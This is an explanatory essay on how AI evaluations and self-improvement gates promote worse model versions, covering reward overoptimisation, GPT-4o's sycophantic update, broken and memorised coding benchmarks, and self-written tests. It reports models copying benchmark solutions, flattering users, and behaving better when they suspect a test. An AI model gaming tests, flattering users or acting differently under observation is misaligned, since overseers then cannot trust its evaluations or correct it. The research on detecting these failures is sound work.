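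Goodhart's law, which describes this problem, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally made the narrower observation, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus an unrelated error, so choosing the highest measure also selects for a favourable error. The winner's curse is one example, but the error need not come from chance. Suppose the candidates' true performances have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a judge's preference for confident wording typically moves their scores by 2 points. If both follow normal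 distributions, the earlier shrinkage formula applies. A candidate that scores 5 points above the average is then expected to be only $5 \times 1/(1+4) = 1$ point better. Adding more tasks doesn't change this fraction, but the higher-scoring version is still more likely to be better.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the observed range but not beyond it. Suppose a company's early versions wrote answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were better. If the company used a score that rewards length, it would choose good versions for a while, but eventually it would choose versions that write 1,500 words, where the extra length only wastes the reader's time. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between cases where the observed range was too narrow to show the true relationship and cases where the relationship itself changes at some point. For example, a wind gauge may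 read too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure because it correlates with the goal, but raising it doesn't advance the goal. Among past versions of the programming assistant, those that ran a project's own tests before finishing may have written better code, because the more careful versions did both. If an engineer now tells the assistant in its prompt to run the tests three times, the number of test runs will rise, but the code may be no better.

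Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with a goal of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. Training a model to pass tests creates a similar incentive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the projects' records of past changes. A version that copies solutions this way scores higher without being better at programming.

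### A useful reward that picks the worst answer

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a faulty measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. The paper proves that the difference depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Rare but large errors make the strong form more likely, because the highest scores are then more likely to come from errors than from quality.

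*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model answers a question in one of three ways, and a reward combines the answer's true quality (60%) with an irrelevant feature (40%):

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

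On ordinary output the reward looks sensible, because it puts the good answer above the mediocre one and the trick is rare. Now let the model write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-n. The trick wins whenever it appears at least once, which has a probability of $1 - 0.98^n$. The averages are then:

| Answers written | Average reward | Average true quality |
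|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The reward keeps rising as the number of answers grows, but quality peaks at four answers. From 19 answers on, choosing by reward is worse than choosing at random. The same arithmetic applies to a search over versions. If each candidate has a 2% chance of exploiting a fault in the grader, such a candidate will win 18% of searches over ten candidates and 87% of searches over a hundred. Testing the winner again on new tasks wouldn't reveal the exploit, because the fault would raise its score there too.

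### The curve measured by Gao and colleagues

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known measurements of this rise and fall. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which uses examples of human choices to predict how much people will like an answer. Overoptimisation means raising the predicted reward so far that the true reward falls.

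Human ratings would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They called its score the gold reward and treated it as the truth. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked the gold reward.

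To express how far the selection had gone, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed from the original model. For best-of-n,

$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which grows slowly. It is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing $d = \sqrt{KL}$, the gold reward approximately followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

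The second formula is for reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The $\alpha$ term describes the initial rise, and the $\beta$ term how quickly the gains turn into losses. The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gold reward of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.0 for the best of about 150, and falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000.

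Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was weaker. More training data helped as well, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A common precaution, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

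They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. Selection leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and its predictions are less accurate for such answers. If regressional Goodhart were the only effect and the errors were normally distributed, the curve would always rise.

A developer who chooses between checkpoints by reward can therefore consistently choose one that is too late. The reward usually rises throughout training, so the last checkpoint usually has the highest score. The formula for reinforcement learning puts the best checkpoint at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which may have come much earlier. The developer needs some measurements of true quality to calculate this point, because they can't tell from the reward alone when training has passed it.

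### What later work confirmed and revised

The experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation, and a reward model is an imperfect substitute for people. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

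In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a checklist of criteria for medical answers. The true score, measured on a different medical benchmark, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and was lower by step 600, while the training score kept rising, reaching 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a larger loss in a model trained on legal questions. The model's answers to 141 of 320 held-out questions went from right to wrong during training and only 4 went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 points. Meanwhile the answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward included separate points for searching often, citing sources and following the required format. The agent learned to collect those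 points, and the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct ones fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

A decline is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a measure is wrong by the same amount for every answer, it still ranks the answers correctly, so no amount of selection will do harm. The paper also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward could rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. A developer therefore has to measure whether and where the decline begins for a particular score.

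Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the true reward rises with the square root of KL at first. Suppose the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer has $M$ human comparisons, of which a share $p$ of the answers is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that no method can raise the average quality by more than

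$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{KL,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit is closely related to the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ on the luck of the best of $N$ candidates. Here it limits the real gain, because even perfect selection can only pick the best of the available answers. The second limit comes from the data. Once KL exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, we can't expect further selection to help. The theory doesn't predict how far quality will fall after that.

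In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest model trained on these comparisons, a formula based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward, and one based on $\ln M$ accounted for 99.0%. The second formula did slightly better when the comparisons contained random errors, so the exact shape is uncertain. Under either formula, a developer needs many times more human data to make a reward safe for slightly more selection.

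### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a false promotion that reached ChatGPT users even though the new version had passed the usual tests. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year. For each one, it usually tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one version, and then evaluated that version.

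OpenAI's April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward during reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering people.

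The combined version then went through the usual review, where it generally scored well on offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who try each model by hand, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice.

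The numbers were positive, but OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions. It rolled the update out from 24 to 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company recognised the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

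A larger A/B test would probably have led to the same decision with more confidence, because users really did like the new version. The test was also less independent of training than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the same kind of rating had just become part of the training reward. A version trained to earn approval can be expected to score well on a test that measures it.

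OpenAI tested the changes in combination, but that was not enough either, because it had no measure of the behaviour that had changed. Only the testers' impressions could reveal a fault nobody had thought to measure. But such impressions are subjective and sometimes wrong, so a company that always followed them would reject some good versions. OpenAI has since promised to add evaluations of sycophancy, and to block a launch because of qualitative evidence even when the A/B test looks good.

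### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

A test's answer key can also be faulty. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks and, in July 2026, withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The earlier estimate of about 30% comes from these two reviews.

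The broken tasks can't explain the whole 57-point rise. Even if models had gone from failing all of them to passing all of them, the score would have risen only 34 points. Models must also have passed many more of the sound tasks, though some models may have copied or remembered the solutions.

For a comparison between versions, the effect depends on the type of fault:

| Fault | What happens | Which version gains |
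|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct solutions fail if they differ from the original fix in some detail | One whose coding style resembles the original programmers' |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check requirements that the task doesn't mention | One that guesses or remembers the requirements |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete solutions pass | One that does less work, since thoroughness earns nothing |
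| Misleading prompt | Following the instructions leads to failure | One that follows instructions less closely |

The Decoder describes a task with a misleading prompt, which called for a single space when the hidden test expected two. A new version that is better than the current one at following instructions exactly will lose points on tasks like this.

Broken tasks only shrink the measured difference between two versions that pass them equally often. If one version passes more of them, that can change which version scores higher. Suppose 60 of the company's 500 tasks have overly strict tests, and version A passes 12 of them while version B passes 30 because its style happens to match the tests. B leads by 15 tasks overall, but it gained 18 on the broken tasks, so A is ahead by three on the other 440.

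Replacing one benchmark in an index can reverse the ranking of two agents. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The agents hadn't changed, but OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the current edition of the index contains neither benchmark.

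### Answers learned during training

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it abandoned in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faults in the unaudited tasks.

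The second problem was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test's tasks or solutions during training. The tasks come from public software projects, which many companies use as training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a setting called `edit_only`, but the task description didn't make this clear. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from its knowledge of Django 4.1.

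OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material, varying its prompts over 15 turns for each task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI published selected examples but no estimate of how much contamination had raised each model's score.

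The possible effect is about as large as the benchmark's recent progress. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the best score had risen 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of those solutions may have been legitimate, and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks. But contamination is especially helpful on underspecified tasks, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements that the description leaves out. As the sound tasks become easy for every model, a growing share of the remaining differences can come from memorization.

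Two versions fine-tuned from the same base model have memorized mostly the same material, so contamination should largely cancel when a developer compares them. It won't cancel if the candidate uses a newer base model or if its extra training data includes the projects in the test. The developer can check for this by testing both versions on new, privately written tasks or on bug reports that appeared after both versions' training data ended.

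Developers know about the problem. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7 both mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their coding scores. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for announcing that many tasks were broken without publishing its verdict on each task. Those verdicts would let other developers recalculate their scores on only the sound tasks.

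### Correct but too slow

Even with flawless tasks and no contamination, a test can give a higher score to a worse version of a model. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this using a test with a time limit, which almost every automatic test needs because a program might run forever. The test counts only tasks the version solves correctly within the limit, while true performance in the example also includes correct answers that take longer.

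Take 500 tasks and an initial version that solves all of them correctly but always just too slowly. Its measured score is zero. The first update solves task 1 instantly and gives up on task 500. The second also solves task 2 instantly and gives up on task 499, and so on. After $i$ updates, the version solves $i$ tasks quickly, fails $i$ tasks, and solves the remaining $500 - 2i$ slowly, so

$$\text{measured score} = \frac{i}{500}, \qquad \text{true performance} = \frac{500 - i}{500}.$$

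| Updates accepted | Measured score | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 20% | 80% |
| 250 | 50% | 50% |

All 250 updates raise the measured score, so a rule that accepts an update whenever the score rises, and only then, will accept them all, and every one is a false promotion. These errors don't come from chance, a biased judge or an attempt to cheat. Adding more tasks under the same time limit wouldn't prevent them if the updates affected those tasks in the same way.

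Moser and colleagues built this sequence to prove a point, and a real search is unlikely to follow it exactly. But a milder form is easy to imagine. If an agent gets ten minutes per task, a version that gives up thorough checking to finish within nine may score higher but write worse code for users who would have waited an hour. The same update is a real improvement for users who need an answer within ten minutes, because true performance depends on what the version is for.

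As a remedy, they propose using the short limit for routine comparisons and occasionally repeating the test with a much longer one. In the example, the first longer test would show that every update had made the model worse. They leave open how far performance could drift if the process that proposes updates learned when the longer tests take place.

### Versions that suspect a test

Developers also compare versions on safety tests, for instance by giving a model chances to break a rule and counting how often it does. Such a test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model may behave better because it suspects it is being tested.

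Suppose a version suspects a test in a share $a$ of the scenarios, and breaks the rules at a rate $r_s$ when it suspects one and $r_u$ when it doesn't. The measured rate is

$$a\,r_s + (1-a)\,r_u.$$

Suppose versions A and B both break the rules in 10% of the scenarios they think are real, and never when they suspect a test. If A suspects a test in 30% of the test scenarios and B in 90%, the measured rate of rule-breaking will be 7% for A and 1% for B. B appears seven times safer, although the two would behave identically with users who don't make them suspect a test.

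A developer can't easily tell how often a model suspects a test. Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, and the models did not always put that awareness into words. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, said it suspected a test about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes the increase more to refusals and their phrasing than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs of unspoken suspicion in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests.

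A better safety score may still reflect a real improvement, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and may follow the rules either way. A developer could check by looking only at the scenarios in which the new version showed no suspicion of being tested. But if the version is suspicious 90% of the time, a test with 1,000 scenarios leaves only about 100 of these. Even if the version broke no rules in any of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its violation rate would extend to almost 4%.

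## Can a system reliably test its own improvements?

A model version may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, but it usually can't change the test. Some self-improving systems can, because they choose the tasks, write the checks and set the pass mark for the changes they make to themselves.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the self-improvement loop into four stages. The system looks for a weakness, proposes a change to itself, evaluates the change, and adopts it if the result is good enough. The simplest loops adopt any change that raises the score. The changed system then begins the next round. Adopting a change that isn't a real improvement can do more damage here than in ordinary development, because later candidates build on the faulty version and may also be written by it.

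### What the system controls

The evaluation stage usually takes one of three forms:

| Arrangement | Who sets the tasks | Who grades | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside benchmark | People outside the loop | An answer key or fixed program | Its answers |
| Judge from the same model family | Usually people | A model with similar training | Its answers, which can come to suit the judge's blind spots |
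| Self-written tests | The system | The system's own checks | Its answers, the tasks and the pass mark |

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code and an outside benchmark of coding tasks measures each new version. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends this design by letting the agent also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Neither agent sets its own tasks, but an agent can still pick up bad habits from a faulty benchmark. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on the extended system in which some benchmark tasks used security certificates that no trusted authority had signed. The system gave its agent a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark.

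Judges tend to favour related models, and a self-improvement loop can amplify that tendency. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a review of 114 studies of self-improving systems, cites an experiment in which a model tried to improve by satisfying its own judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of answers that matched a hidden key stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so a second judge may not be an independent check. If the first judge's bias grows by $\Delta b$ during the loop and the second judge shares a fraction $\lambda$ of that increase, the second judge will overstate the gain by $\lambda \Delta b$. In this experiment $\Delta b$ was 22 points, so a judge that shared half of the increase would have reported an 11-point gain when there was none.

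In 14 of the 90 reviewed studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving, the system could change its evaluator, and eight of the 14 reported no fixed outside reference for those changes. When the tests change, the developer has to run the incumbent again on the newest ones, as with a change of judge, but those tests can share the candidate's mistakes. Suppose the programming assistant writes version B of itself along with 20 new tests, and wrongly assumes in both that dates always put the month first. B passes all 20 tests and version A, which reads dates correctly, passes 12, so B scores higher because of the shared mistake, even though the assistant didn't try to cheat.

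### Ten rounds of Atari

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied self-written tests using programs that play Atari video games. Each run started with a weak program and a first set of tests, and a language model with fixed parameters rewrote both over ten rounds. The researchers then had the final program play 30 complete games under conditions the model had never seen, such as a console that sometimes repeated the previous move. The program's average result, called its hidden score, stands in for its true performance.

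Seven models each worked on five games. In all 35 cases, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, and usually above 0.9. In 15 of those cases, the program's hidden score was worse than that of random play. On Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, GPT-5.5's program scored 1.00 on the model's own tests, but its hidden score was 7.4, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human player.

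Six of the 15 were on Pong, where random play already loses almost every point, so the count makes the programs look slightly worse than they were. A self-score of 1.00 also means only that the program passed the tests, not that it is predicted to play at a human level. But a test on which nearly every version gets full marks is useless for choosing between versions.

Some models never found a good strategy, and others found one and then lost it. In one run on Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-score stayed near 1.00 throughout, which gave the model no indication that performance had dropped.

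### A sealed test for the Atari programs

Guo and colleagues tried several remedies on Breakout. One rule let the model change its tests only to make them stricter, and another required each new program to beat a trivial baseline. For four of the six models tested, each of these two rules led to a lower hidden score than having no rule. A model can write stricter tests for the wrong situations, and a program can beat a trivial baseline while playing worse than the program it replaces.

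A third remedy let the model's own tests decide, but restored the previous program and tests when a candidate failed. The fourth, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), uses a sealed test. The incumbent and the candidate both play a fixed set of games that the model can neither see nor change. If their average scores are $b$ and $c$, SEAL accepts the candidate when

$$c \ge b - \delta,$$

where the slack $\delta$ is a fixed share of the incumbent's score or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. Otherwise, it restores the old program and the old tests. The model learns only whether SEAL accepted the change, the kind of one-bit feedback that also limits adaptive overfitting. To find out whether secrecy mattered, the researchers ran a further version that revealed the sealed test's scores.

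The table gives the average hidden score over three runs. The number after ± is half the distance between the best and worst run.

| Model | No check | Own tests, with restoring | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
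| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models did better with SEAL than with no check. If SEAL made no difference, this would happen only once in 64 such experiments. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because there were only three runs per model and their results varied widely. Doubao's best and worst runs with SEAL were 52 points apart.

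It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from secrecy. Revealing the scores changed neither the average nor the range for DeepSeek, and it lowered the results by only about 2 points for Gemini and MiniMax. Doubao, whose results varied the most, had the largest drop.

A follow-up experiment weakens the case for an outside test in particular. The number of candidates could differ between conditions in the main experiment, so Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with four models and equal numbers of candidates. The average hidden score was 7.7 with no check, 13.9 when the model's own tests decided and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain therefore came from using the model's own tests and restoring the old version. In the main experiment, however, that approach did no better than no check, averaging 9.6 against 9.8 for the five models that finished. GPT-5.5's score when its own tests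 decided was 7.2 in one experiment and 19.9 in the other. Because the results vary so much, it is hard to say how much an outside test adds.

The follow-up suggests that the checks help programs keep good strategies. Programs reached similar peaks under all three conditions, but between their peak and the end of the run they lost an average of 6.9 points without a check and about half a point with either check. SEAL can't supply good strategies, though, and on Pong, DeepSeek and MiniMax lost every point with or without it. Across Pong and two other games, SEAL did better than no check in nine of 12 comparisons, equally well in two and worse in one.

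SEAL also made a false promotion in one DeepSeek run, accepting a program that raised the sealed score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so it never returned to the better program. The slack is another weakness, because small losses can add up. With a slack of 5%, ten promotions that each lose 5% would leave only 60% of the original performance.

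All of this evidence comes from video games, which have an unambiguous score and can be replayed any number of times. A company whose assistant gives written advice would find it much harder to build a sealed test.

### How much can the visible evidence show?

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on any gate, meaning any rule that accepts or rejects changes. Let $P_+$ be the probabilities of everything the gate might observe when a change is harmless or better, and $P_-$ the probabilities when the change makes the system worse. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the gate rejects a good change and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a bad one. Then

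$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-).$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_+$ and $P_-$ give to the same event. Acceptance is an event with probability $1-\alpha$ under $P_+$ and $\beta$ under $P_-$, so $(1-\alpha)-\beta$ can't exceed TV.

Suppose that 95% of good changes pass all of the assistant's own tests, but so do 85% of bad ones, because the tests often share the assistant's mistakes. If the gate uses only whether a change passed, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.10, so the two error rates must add up to at least 90%. Accepting every change that passes reaches that minimum, because it rejects 5% of good changes ($\alpha = 5\%$) and accepts 85% of bad ones ($\beta = 85\%$). If half of all proposed changes are bad, 47% of the accepted ones will be bad too. A stricter rule based on the same result could accept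 fewer bad changes only by rejecting more good ones.

Suppose a change must also pass a sealed test, which 80% of good changes and 30% of bad ones pass, independently of the assistant's tests. The combined gate rejects 24% of good changes ($\alpha$) and accepts 25.5% of bad ones ($\beta$). The sum falls from 90% to 49.5%, and only 25% of accepted changes are bad. The sealed test is far from perfect, but it helps because its errors differ from those of the assistant's tests.

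The inequality applies to every gate, including SEAL, so it doesn't show that self-written tests are uninformative. TV could be close to 1 for a system that writes good tests, and only an experiment can establish how low it is for a particular system. The Atari results suggest that TV was low for these models and games, but newer models may write better tests.

### The program that does the opposite

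Moser and colleagues' timeout example showed a score rising while true performance fell. They also prove, more generally, that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else for all possible programs.

The proof uses a very simple measure of performance, in which a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. Let the incumbent be a program that outputs 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and follows these steps:

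1. It runs the gate on the incumbent and itself.
2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0, so the gate has accepted a version that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement.

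Adding randomness doesn't help. If a gate tossed coins and was wrong at most a third of the time, a program could work through all the possible tosses and take the more likely verdict. That program would be the perfect gate that the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the candidate it misjudges harder to write, but that candidate still exists.

The theorem is a worst-case result about programs that nobody is likely to write by accident. It doesn't estimate how often a practical gate errs or imply that systems can't improve. It also isn't a reason to prefer outside tests to self-written ones, because it applies to every fully automatic gate, whoever wrote it. It doesn't cover gates that consult a person, though people make mistakes too.

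Giving up one of the two guarantees also avoids the problem. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. In *Goedel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more useful version, a system that rewrites itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that such a system must miss infinitely many improvements, because not every improvement can be proved. Such proofs are also usually impractical to find for a working agent, so *Darwin Godel Machine* uses benchmark results instead.

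A time limit also removes the paradox. A gate that runs each candidate for up to a minute takes longer than a minute to decide, so a candidate that runs the gate inside itself can't finish in time. The gate can then correctly identify every improvement, but only as measured by the time-limited score.

### A better system or a better improver?

Many self-improvement studies aim to build a system that gets better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. *Darwin Godel Machine* assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at self-improvement, because rewriting its own code is a coding task.

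In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's score predicts how well its descendants will perform. They studied systems in which each agent can produce several modified copies, which then produce copies of their own. They compared the scores that two earlier methods used to pick parents with the best result each parent's descendants achieved. On two coding benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44. High-scoring agents often had disappointing descendants, and agents with modest scores sometimes had successful ones.

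Their alternative pools the test attempts of an agent and all its descendants and scores the agent by the share that succeeded. To keep the comparison fair, they left out the branch that contained the best descendant. The correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.63. Part of this increase may come from having more data, because a noisy score predicts poorly even when the underlying skill matters. The best result among an agent's descendants also tends to rise with their number through luck alone.

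The new method's final agent solved 56.7% of 60 tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. This two-task difference could easily be due to chance. The new method also used less than half as much computing, 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231.

A rising series of accepted changes is not good evidence of a better improver either. Chen and colleagues consider a loop that tests 99 useless proposals and accepts each one that beats the current record. If the errors are independent, the $i$-th score is the highest so far with probability $1/i$. Counting the initial system as the first score, the expected number of accepted proposals is

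$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} = 4.2.$$

The main run of AIDE², the research agent in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, accepted seven of 99 proposals. Two further runs accepted two and four, for an average of 4.3. Real loops don't match the assumptions exactly, since errors on shared tasks are related and some proposals never ran. Still, the number of accepted changes is almost no evidence that AIDE² improved; the evidence comes from its gains on held-out benchmarks.

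Those gains still don't show that the later agent was better at improving agents. As a loop runs, both the improver and the agent it works on change. A later round may produce a bigger gain because the agent had an obvious fault to fix, or a smaller one because little was left to fix. To isolate the improver's effect, researchers would need to give an earlier and a later improver copies of the same agent and equal budgets, then test what each produces.

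AIDE²'s developers ran a test of this kind, comparing an agent that the loop had discovered with the human-engineered agent that had driven the loop until then. Each ran three times for 50 steps, starting from the same agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The discovered agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, which might mean it searches faster. The developers call the result inconclusive because three runs were too few and more would have cost too much. The close averages don't show that the two agents are equally good, since each agent's results varied between runs.

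Studies rarely compare an updated improver with the original under equal conditions. Of the 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver. Chen and colleagues found that 23 of these made some related comparison, but only four used identical starting points and equal budgets. In one of the four, the updated improver raised the starting system's score by 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original.

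Only 22% of the 90 studies repeated the whole loop and checked the results independently, and 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose it. A language model did most of the classifying for the review and made many mistakes. In a random sample of papers that people checked, the figures were 14% and 45%, so the published evidence is probably weaker than the main figures suggest.

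### What self-testing is good for

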